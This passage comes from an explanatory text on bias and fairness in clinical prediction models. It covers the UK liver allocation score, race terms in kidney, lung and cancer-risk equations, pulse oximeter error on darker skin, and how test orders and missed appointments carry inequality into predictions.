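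Younger patients usually have more time to wait. In the invented example, the older patient will die within a year without this liver, while the younger patient may get another one during the next four years. Giving the first liver to the older patient could save both. The score's formula does not include the possibility of a later transplant, but prioritizing urgent cases can still lead to both patients being saved.

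After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and mortality became similar across age groups. That could be considered fair if every patient should face the same risk of dying on the list. But the argument for making younger patients wait works only if they get a liver in time, and waiting can itself do harm. In 2023, the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered the score by accident and found she could not appeal against it. A liver specialist told the paper that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were.

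TechInformed, a trade publication, cites a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer for a liver, on average, than those over 60. According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant responded that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. About 700 people were waiting at any one time, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year.

The evidence on deaths depends partly on which events count. Some patients become too ill for surgery and leave the waiting list before they die, so a count of deaths on the list would miss them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* includes them by counting patients who died on the list or left it because their condition had worsened. In the periods before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or left for this reason within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure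 has ranged from 6% to 12%, so by this measure results have been better in some years but not all.

A longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest adults first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who received a liver with patients who did not, over a period well beyond five years. The difference in average survival was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years at 70 and over. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a transplant. The measure also excludes survival beyond a fixed point, which can still leave out decades of a young person's life.

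### What has changed since 2018

The first major revision of the score concerned cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) criticised the score's results and lack of transparency. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise similar patients without cancer. Cancer patients therefore seemed to have less need of a transplant, and rarely received one through the score in its first three years.

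The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so the problem was not visible in either model on its own. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the calculations in October 2022 and, in May 2023, stopped giving weight to whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, but neither change removed the five-year limit.

A wider review followed in 2025. In a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for more emphasis on years gained after the first five and for the score to include quality of life on the waiting list. One patient described an itch that made sleep almost impossible, and others said they were existing rather than living. Survival curves do not reflect these experiences if the patient is unlikely to die soon.

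The review's draft recommended a score that measures need and advised against using age without adjustment. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, supports both recommendations, but the first only if the score also covers quality of life and other clinical factors. It also supports a right of appeal and a tool for calculating scores. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. In December, NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow (Manas, 2025). Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 critique, is one of the two people leading that work.

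### Whose benefit counts?

The British Liver Trust describes three possible goals for sharing out livers: giving them to the sickest people first (need), to those who will live longest after a transplant (utility), or to those for whom a transplant adds the most life (benefit).

In the invented example, ranking by need puts the older patient first, because that patient would live for one year without the operation and the younger patient for four. Ranking by utility puts the younger patient first, because that patient would live for 30 years after the operation and the older patient for 10. Ranking by benefit puts the older patient first if benefit is counted over only five years, and the younger patient first if it is counted over a lifetime. All of these rankings use the same correct predictions.

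Narayanan and colleagues object that calculating benefit also leaves out things many people think matter, such as whether patients were born with their disease. Adding quality of life would require choosing how to measure it. Counting suffering on the waiting list would help patients whose disease is painful but slow. Giving less weight to years of poorer health after a transplant would instead put some disabled people further down the list.

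A more accurate model could improve the predictions behind any of these rankings, but people would still have to choose which ranking to use. Likewise, a radiologist could grade every knee X-ray perfectly on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale and still give a lower grade to a knee that hurts every day than to one that never hurts. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the grade is supposed to measure damage or pain.

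## Should race be an input to a clinical model?

Race is the most disputed input to clinical models. Several common medical calculations have included it, usually to adjust the result for Black patients. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race.

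### How race entered clinical equations

Claims that Black and White bodies work differently are much older than the equations. *Reassessing the Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a course for medical students, gives early American examples. Thomas Jefferson claimed that Black people's lungs worked poorly and that this suited them to fieldwork. In 1851, the physician Samuel Cartwright used supposed physical differences to justify slavery. W. E. B. Du Bois and Kelly Miller later criticised the medical literature for ignoring history and social conditions.

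Modern developers usually added race because an equation's average error differed between Black patients and others. A race term could remove that difference without explaining it. The best-known case is kidney function, which doctors assess by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the number of millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood.

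Some studies found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. In 1999, researchers adjusted an equation to account for this difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the studies used to support the change included few Black patients and that the theory behind it was false. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes the theory as a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle.

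### What the kidney multiplier did

A later equation, published in 2009 and known as CKD-EPI, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

eGFR is the estimated GFR and Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. When creatinine is above κ, the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect.

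For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the estimate without the multiplier is 141 × (3.5/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^55, or 18.4. If the laboratory has recorded him as Black, the estimate is 18.4 × 1.159, or 21.4.

In the United States, adults on the kidney transplant list start building up waiting time when their GFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and people with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) sets out these rules in a briefing for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list. The man in the example would be building up waiting time with an estimate of 18.4 but not with an estimate of 21.4.

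A Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the figure without the multiplier had fallen to 20/1.159, or 17.3. If a patient's kidney function falls by r points a year, the delay in years is:

(20 − 17.3) / r = 2.7 / r

A patient who loses three points a year would start about 11 months late. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports a study in which the median potential delay for Black patients was half a year. The multiplier could also delay an earlier step, referral to a kidney specialist, which doctors commonly make when the estimate falls below 30. A Black patient's estimate did not fall to 30 until the figure without the multiplier had reached 25.9.

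Underestimating kidney function can also harm patients. Doctors reduce the dose of some drugs, or avoid them, when a patient's kidneys work poorly, so an underestimate can deprive someone of a useful treatment.

### The 2021 equation

Some hospitals simply stopped using the multiplier, which gave Black patients the same estimate as anyone else with the same age, sex and creatinine level. The developers of CKD-EPI instead fitted the equation again without race:

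eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

κ stays the same, while α becomes −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women, according to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*. The man in the example gets an estimate of 19.8, just low enough to qualify. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of two national kidney organisations recommended that every US laboratory adopt this equation immediately.

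The developers compared each equation's estimates with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. A positive figure in the table means the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
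| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 |

The old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function, and the 2021 creatinine equation underestimated it by almost the same amount. The difference in error between Black and non-Black participants more than doubled. These errors are modest for most individuals, since with every equation, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value.

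More representative data would not close the gap in errors between the groups. When two groups have different average creatinine levels at the same GFR, a creatinine equation without race has to compromise between them. When the developers varied the share of Black participants in the training data from 0% to 100%, the errors within each group shifted, but the gap between the groups stayed the same.

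Adding another blood marker, cystatin C, did reduce it. Cystatin C levels depend much less on race, so leaving race out of the equation with both markers reduces accuracy less. The cystatin C test is less common than the creatinine test, and the developers called for faster and cheaper ways to measure cystatin C.

Changing the equation also changes who is diagnosed with chronic kidney disease. The developers of the 2021 creatinine equation projected that it would raise the share of Black American adults with the disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, and lower the share among other adults from 11.7% to about 10%. Roughly 600,000 more Black adults would have the diagnosis, and roughly three million fewer adults of other races would. Some of those Black adults would get earlier treatment and others an unnecessary diagnosis, while doctors might miss early disease in some of the other adults.

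*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that American health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged a nationwide move to race-free estimates for decisions about medicines. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without its adjustment for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, because fewer Black people live in European countries. In the developers' test, that version had the largest error for Black participants.

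### Giving back lost waiting time

In July 2022, the OPTN banned race-based estimates for transplant listing. This helped future candidates, but those already on the list kept start dates based on the old equation. From January 2023, the OPTN required every kidney transplant programme to search for old test results from its Black candidates. For example, if a candidate's estimate was 22 with the multiplier but 19 without it, the candidate's waiting time would now begin on the date of that test. The OPTN had first proposed a voluntary search, but most public comments favoured making it compulsory.

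HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had received corrections to their wait time by June 2025. They gained a median of 1.7 years, and people typically wait three to five years for a transplant. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began, then levelled off. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that the rate rose for Black patients whether they joined the list before or after starting dialysis.

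The researchers compared rates before and after the policy, so other changes during that time could have contributed. The transplant rate among other candidates did not change significantly. But the overall rate was rising, and moving one person up a waiting list moves someone else down, so other candidates might have received more kidneys without the policy.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than a third of Black candidates had received a correction. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and some transplant centres had fewer staff to search for old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one centre received a correction, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Patients who rarely saw a doctor may have lost as much waiting time as anyone without having an old blood test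 to prove it. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a proposal to require programmes to record which sources they search and tell every candidate what they found.

### Lung function

Removing race from the kidney equation lowered Black patients' estimated kidney function, which mostly gave them earlier access to care. The effect is more mixed for lung function. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, and doctors compare the result with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades they expected less from Black patients, so the same reading looked healthier in a Black patient than in a White one. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* describes this as part of a long and controversial history of race correction.

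Suppose the old equations predict that a White man will exhale 3.6 litres and that a Black man of the same age and height will exhale 15% less, or 3.06 litres. A new equation predicts 3.4 litres for both. Doctors call anything below 80% of the predicted value impaired.

| Patient | Air breathed out | Old result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 2.6 litres | 85% (normal) | 76% (impaired) |
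| White man | 2.8 litres | 78% (impaired) | 82% (normal) |

The Black patient may now qualify for disability payments. He may also fail the medical test for a job such as firefighting, or a surgeon may decide his lungs are too weak for surgery to remove a cancer. The White patient may lose a disability payment but pass the job's medical test.

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, James Diao and colleagues projected that a race-free lung-function equation would raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut those to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. It would also change whether about 2.3 million people in the United States met the lung-function requirements for certain jobs. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

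The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung medicine, now recommends against race-based equations. CERCA, a New York City coalition that works to end race adjustment, counts that recommendation among its successes.

### The case for removing race

The best-known argument for removing race is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), in which Darshali Vyas and colleagues reviewed race-adjusted tools from many areas of medicine. They found that developers often gave no explanation for the adjustment, or one backed by weak evidence. Race is a social category, and people whom a hospital records as Black can have very different ancestry, diets and living conditions. A single multiplier applies the same average difference to all of them.

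They also warn that including race in a model can preserve the inequality it reflects. One of their examples is a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than otherwise similar White women, which could lead doctors to steer them towards another caesarean. Marital status and insurance were also associated with success in the underlying data, but the developers left them out. If unequal care or living conditions caused the lower success rate, the calculator gave doctors a reason to offer these women less because of past disadvantage.

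Vyas and colleagues do not reject every use of race. They suggest that developers ask whether the evidence for an adjustment is robust, whether a plausible cause could explain the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce inequality or increase it. The kidney multiplier had some statistical support, since Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average. It does badly on the other two questions, because nobody had established why the levels differed, and the multiplier delayed care for a group that already had over three times the White rate of kidney failure.

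### The case for keeping race in some models

Leaving race out can also harm the patients it is supposed to protect. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* notes developers' concern that models without race may be less accurate for everyone and may especially disadvantage minority groups. If two groups with the same recorded features have different risks, a model without race predicts a risk between the two, which is too low for the higher-risk group.

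Such a difference can arise when one group's records are worse. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this with family history of colorectal cancer. Doctors treat a family history as a warning sign, but "no family history" in a patient's records can also mean that nobody asked or the patient did not know. The researchers used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and most recruited at community health centres.

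Black participants developed slightly more colorectal cancer over ten years than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%). More of them said they did not know whether relatives had had cancer. The researchers fitted one model without race and another in which race could change both the overall risk and the weight of family history:

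log odds of cancer = a + b × F + c × R + d × F × R + other terms

F is 1 if the person reported a family history, and R is 1 if the person is Black. The last coefficient, d, lets family history have a different effect in each group. The fitted model multiplies the odds by 1.80 if F is 1, by 1.38 if R is 1, and by a further 0.56 if both are 1. For people who are otherwise alike, this gives the following odds relative to a White person with no reported family history.

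| | No reported family history | Reported family history |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 1 | 1.80 |
| Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

Reported family history helped predict risk for White participants but had almost no predictive value for Black participants. The model without race applied the same increase of 1.26 for a family history to everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, while the model with race was better calibrated for both.

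Adding race to the model had little effect on how well it ranked participants by risk. The AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. But adding race had a larger effect on who would get priority for screening. Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

The researchers did not have relatives' medical records, so they inferred from the survey answers that Black participants' family histories were less complete. They found the same pattern after adjusting for income, education and insurance, and after changing how they coded the "don't know" answers. The race term probably also reflects other causes, such as unequal access to screening, which can prevent cancer by finding growths early. If so, the term would raise the predicted risk of a Black person who had been screened regularly, even if their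 risk was no higher than a similar White person's.

Zink and colleagues do not recommend race terms in every model, because a race term may not help if the label is biased, as spending and diagnoses can be. Colorectal cancer is a safer label because cancer registries and death records capture many cases, and the results held up when the researchers changed how they defined a case. Collecting better family histories would address the problem more directly, but a hospital that needs a model now has to work with the records it has.

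### Does a better prediction change the decision?

A more accurate estimate helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is ill, C the harm of treating someone who is not, and p the patient's true risk. Treatment is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when p is above the threshold t = C/(B + C). The gain from treating is then:

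pB − (1 − p)C = (B + C)(p − t)

A patient whose true risk is close to the treatment threshold gains or loses little from being treated. Suppose the threshold is 10%, so that treating nine healthy people does as much harm as treating one sick person does good. A group of 100 people has a true risk of 12%, but a model without race estimates it at 9%, so doctors treat none of them. Twelve people miss a treatment they needed, and 88 avoid one they didn't need, which does about as much good as treating 9.8 sick people. The net loss is equivalent to missing about two sick people. A race term that changed people's estimates by more than this, but never moved them across the threshold, would change no decisions.

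Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, apply this kind of reasoning to UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in children under two with a fever. Getting a urine sample quickly from a child this young usually requires a catheter, which is uncomfortable, so doctors use the calculator to decide whether the sample is worth the discomfort. The calculator recommends a catheter when the risk of infection is at least 2%. The first version, from 2018, included whether the child was Black. The 2022 version dropped race and added how long the fever had lasted and whether the child had had an infection before.

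Anderson and colleagues compared the two versions on 292 children, 112 of them Black. The gap between Black and other children in the share of infections caught, a common measure of fairness, was 44 percentage points with the old version and 14 with the new one.

They then built a decision tree that followed each child from the catheter to the urine test, antibiotics and possible return visits, and gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The average expected value was 0.950 with both versions. The gap between the groups favoured Black children with both versions. It narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, but that change could be due to chance (P = 0.44). Many individual recommendations still changed. The new version added a catheter recommendation for 27 Black children and withdrew it for seven. Among the other children, it added eight and withdrew 35.

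The result depends heavily on the researchers' choice to value outcomes by cost. In their tree, a missed infection costs another $900 emergency visit and about $4 of antibiotics. The tree does not count the child's pain or the risk that a delay will damage the kidneys. If missed infections were assigned a higher cost, the comparison would depend more on which version catches them. The study was also small, and it cannot isolate the effect of race because the new version differed from the old one in two added inputs as well as in race. It does give a good reason to check the consequences of a change before calling it fairer.

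### Replacing race with what it stands for

If race predicts an outcome because it stands in for something else, developers can try to measure that instead. Measuring cystatin C does this in the kidney equation, and including a history of earlier infections may do so in UTICalc. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) calls for clinical tools to account for social and environmental factors, such as structural racism, instead of treating race as a sign of biological difference.

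Heart disease risk calculators are the most prominent example. An older American calculator gave Black patients a higher ten-year risk than otherwise similar patients. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warns that this could lead doctors to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins disproportionately to Black patients, and notes that the race factor later became optional. In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which leave out race, for adults aged 30 to 79. They use familiar risk factors such as blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, and add kidney function. Doctors can also enter a social deprivation index, which scores the area where a patient lives on measures such as poverty, education and housing.

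Replacing race with measures of poverty and kidney function answers part of the objection to race terms, because poverty and poor kidney function can plausibly cause heart disease in patients of any race. A patient in a poor area gets a higher risk estimate whatever their race, and no patient gets one merely for being Black.

But the index describes an area, so it will be wrong about a rich person in a poor neighbourhood. It also leaves out harms that do not depend on where someone lives, such as discrimination by doctors. If these harms raise the risk for Black patients, PREVENT can still underestimate it. PREVENT's kidney estimate comes from the 2021 equation, which errs in opposite directions for Black patients and others, so this input reintroduces some of the racial difference. A model can also infer race from inputs that seem unrelated to it.

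Whether a social measure helps disadvantaged patients depends on what a high score leads to. A high heart disease risk score leads to preventive treatment. If surgeons used a similar score to decide who was too risky to operate on, adding deprivation could make the estimates more accurate but also lead surgeons to refuse more poor patients.

### Accuracy, benefit and legitimacy

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to test, if there is a trustworthy measure to compare against, such as directly measured GFR. By that standard, the equation with both creatinine and cystatin C is the most accurate race-free option in the table. But another equation may do more for Black patients who need a transplant. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* describes a study in which the race-free creatinine equation seemed to do the most to reduce racial differences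 in waiting time before dialysis, while differences remained with the two-marker equation.

The creatinine equation may do better here partly because it underestimates Black patients' kidney function and so puts them on the list earlier. That may compensate for a disadvantage, since kidney disease appears to progress faster in Black patients and doctors often refer them later. An earlier study by the same lead researcher, Elaine Ku, suggested listing Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function instead. That would make the adjustment explicit and let doctors use the most accurate estimate for other purposes, such as setting drug doses.

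Such a rule would also use race openly, which many people would find harder to accept than an error in an equation. Whether using race is legitimate depends partly on what it represents. The waiting-time correction also depends on race, because only candidates whose records list them as Black can receive it. But it uses race to identify the people whose laboratory results were multiplied by 1.159, which requires no assumption about their muscles. Even so, transplant programmes have had to decide how to confirm a candidate's race, and commenters warned the OPTN against excluding people of mixed ethnic background.

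A race term that improves a model's predictions can be unsuitable when the model is used to judge care. Medicare compares the number of deaths at each dialysis centre with the number expected for its patients, and the calculation has included race and ethnicity. In July 2025, officials stopped collecting some of that information. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that removing race could make thousands of centres look better or worse even if their care stays the same. The adjustment may well predict deaths accurately. But if centres everywhere treated one group of patients badly, the adjustment would raise the expected number of deaths in that group, and a centre could meet the standard while treating those patients as badly as other centres do.

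## How do other input features carry inequality into a prediction?

A model that leaves out race can still treat racial groups unequally through its other inputs. A blood oxygen reading depends on the device as well as the patient, a missing test result may depend on which doctor was on duty, and a missed appointment may depend on the bus service.

### Vital signs can reveal a patient's race

A proxy feature is an input that carries information about which group a patient belongs to. Postcodes are a familiar example, but routine bedside measurements can also be proxies. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could predict the recorded race or ethnicity of American intensive care patients from four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen).

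The researchers matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, so that the software could not tell the groups apart by picking out younger or sicker people. Boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.74, or 0.78 when the researchers matched ages exactly instead of within five years. They then varied the measurements and found that some of the information came from an arterial line, a thin tube that measures blood pressure and oxygen inside an artery.

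| Inputs | AUC for telling Black from White patients |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen from a finger sensor | 0.72 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen from an artery | 0.60 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure from an artery | 0.63 |
| How often staff took the measurements | 0.57 |

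The finger sensor, called a pulse oximeter, provided the most information. But the AUC was still 0.64 with only measurements from inside an artery, and the researchers could not tell where the remaining information came from. They suggest that the severity score they used for matching may not work equally well in each group, or doctors may choose patients for arterial lines differently.

The study did not test any model that guides care, so it shows a condition for harm and not harm itself. Whether a proxy feature does damage depends largely on the label. For a patient with features x, a model without race predicts an average of the groups' recorded rates, weighted by the chance that such a patient belongs to each group:

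P(recorded | x) = Σ P(g | x) × P(recorded | x, g)

In the earlier example of two equally large groups with a true risk of 10%, doctors diagnosed 9% of people in A and 6% in B, and a model without information about group membership predicted 7.5% for everyone. If a patient's vital signs indicate an 80% chance that they belong to B, the prediction falls to 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 6%, or 6.6%. With accurate labels, both recorded rates would be 10%, and information about group membership would not change the prediction.

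Developers sometimes remove proxy features to prevent this, but Velichkovska and colleagues point out that vital signs are too important to clinical decisions to remove.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation from how much light the blood absorbs. Skin pigment can affect the result. Many studies used race as a stand-in for skin tone, but *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone with an instrument. The study tested five fingertip devices that England's health service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. The participants were 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, where staff could compare each reading with an arterial blood sample.

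At the same true oxygen saturation, oximeter readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. This small difference had a large effect near the levels at which patients should seek help. When the true value was 92% or lower, the reading was above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common for dark skin, and the standard measure of an oximeter's overall accuracy showed no clear pattern by skin tone.

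The devices were cheap home models, so the figures may not apply to hospital monitors, but American hospital data show a similar problem. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive care patients in which the oximeter missed low oxygen in 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients.

Training can correct for an error that is the same in everyone, but not for one that varies between patients with the same reading. If every oximeter read two points too high, a model would learn to associate a reading of 94% with the risk of a patient whose true saturation is 92%. But suppose 100 patients have a reading of 93%. Of these, 80 have a true saturation of 92% and a 10% risk of death. The other 20, who have darker skin, have a true saturation of 90% and a 20% risk. If nothing else in the data distinguishes the two groups, an accurate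 model predicts 12% for all 100 patients, which is slightly too high for the 80 and much too low for the 20.

Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, measured this effect with pairs of models that differed in only one input. One model used the oximeter reading, and the other used the oxygen saturation from a blood sample taken within five minutes of that reading. The data contained 163,396 paired measurements from 34,252 American intensive care patients.

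For patients whose oximeter read at least three points too high, the model correctly predicted 63% of deaths with the blood measurement and 59% with the oximeter. Yet its overall accuracy for these patients was higher with the oximeter, because the falsely high readings led it to predict survival more often and most patients survive. A developer who checked only accuracy would have chosen the biased input.

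Hidden low oxygen was more common among Black patients than White patients in these data (3.8% against 2.8%), but the drop in performance for Black patients as a group was not statistically significant. Predictions for Asian patients were significantly worse on some measures. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so comparing racial groups may have diluted the effect. The study shows that a biased input made models miss more deaths in past records, which is stronger evidence than the vital signs study provides. However, no hospital used these models, so they did not harm any patients.

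Adjusting pulse oximeter readings for the patient's race would not reliably correct them. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 2.60 points in Black patients and 1.71 points in all patients. The difference between racial groups grew as the reading fell, so subtracting a fixed amount for each race would correct too little at the low readings that matter most. It would also apply the same correction to light-skinned and dark-skinned Black patients.

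How much these errors change patients' care is less certain. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found too little evidence for firm conclusions about unequal clinical effects. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined racial differences in doctors' decisions to ventilate patients through a tube. It used two American datasets to estimate how much of the difference was due to oxygen measurements rather than other aspects of a patient's condition.

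In both datasets, differences in the oxygen measurements lowered the share of Black patients who received ventilation by less than half a percentage point, possibly because doctors rely on other signs when deciding whether to start it. But the differences lengthened ventilation for Black patients by an estimated 2.3 hours in one dataset and 7.4 hours in the other. These estimates depend on assumptions about cause and effect. The oxygen measurements included both true saturation and the oximeter's error, so part of the estimated effects may come from real differences in patients' oxygen levels.

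Better devices would help both doctors and models. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that recommends testing oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. However, Martin and colleagues note that the guidance would accept a 1.5-point difference between light and dark skin at the saturations they studied, which is as large as the worst difference they found. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is only a second-tier priority for the FDA's 2027 fiscal year.

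### Test orders record a doctor's suspicion

Medical records contain a blood test result only if someone ordered the test. Many models need a value for every patient, so developers fill the gaps. Martins and colleagues replaced missing vital signs and laboratory results with the midpoint of the normal range, which treats untested patients as if their results were normal. Other developers add an input for whether the test took place. This can improve predictions because the absence of a result often helps to predict the outcome.

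In a 2018 *BMJ* study, Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber examined 272 laboratory tests at two hospitals in Boston. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years, regardless of the result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Timing can be informative because a blood test at three in the morning, for example, suggests that someone was worried about the patient.

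A model that uses test orders reflects doctors' judgement, including any tendency to overlook illness in one group. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Doctors test 80 of the ill patients in A but only 50 in B. They also test 90 healthy patients in each group. Later examinations identify every ill patient, so the labels are correct.

| | Ill patients among those tested | Ill patients among those not tested |
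|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |
| Group B | 50 of 140 (36%) | 50 of 860 (5.8%) |
| Both groups | 130 of 310 (42%) | 70 of 1,690 (4.1%) |

A model whose only input is whether the patient had the test predicts a risk of 42% for tested patients and 4.1% for untested patients. It gives the low score to half of the ill patients in group B but only a fifth of those in group A. Because the labels are correct, comparing missed cases between the groups would reveal the problem.

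The Boston study shows that test orders carry information about doctors' suspicions, but not that doctors suspect illness less readily in some groups. The British kidney disease data offer some evidence of unequal testing, since women were less likely than men to have a test. Together, the studies show how a model with test orders as inputs could serve one group worse, but neither tested whether one did.

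The problem is probably smaller when staff have less choice about what to measure. In the vital signs study, measurement frequency predicted race only weakly (AUC 0.57). Intensive care staff measure vital signs routinely, whereas a doctor usually has to decide whether to order a particular blood test.

### Missed appointments and overbooking

Some clinics use a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-book those patients' slots. Earlier missed appointments are an obvious input, but patients may have missed them because they had no transport, childcare or paid time off. The model's prediction of their behaviour then reflects these barriers.

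If two patients have no-show risks of p and q, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both arrive is (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 81% for two patients with a 10% risk each and 36% for two with a 40% risk each. A clinic that wants to keep waiting times short will therefore double-book the patients with a 40% risk. When both turn up, one of them has to wait, while the patients with a 10% risk don't share their slots. Even if the predictions are perfectly accurate and the labels correct, people who overcame the barriers to attending still have to wait.

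Michele Samorani and colleagues studied this problem in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2022), with data from a large American specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. They combined a no-show model with scheduling software that minimised the total cost of patients' waiting and doctors' idle time and overtime. Under the resulting schedules, Black patients would wait about 30% longer than other patients. They could remove the gap with almost no increase in total cost by making the software also minimise the racial difference in waiting.

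This study comes closer to showing harm than the study of test orders because it followed the prediction to a decision and its consequence. But the researchers calculated the waiting times from their own schedules rather than observing actual waits. They also expected long waits to discourage people from coming back, which would further raise those people's predicted risk, but this remains a hypothesis.

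Removing demographic inputs may not keep inequality out of a prediction. In 2020, Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco, described a model in a commercial health record system that predicted missed appointments using ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class. They noted that past missed appointments are also likely to reflect a patient's income. They preferred to use the predictions to help patients attend. Clinics could phone the patients with the highest scores or offer them a free ride, instead of double-booking their appointments.

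### When leaving out an input improves a prediction

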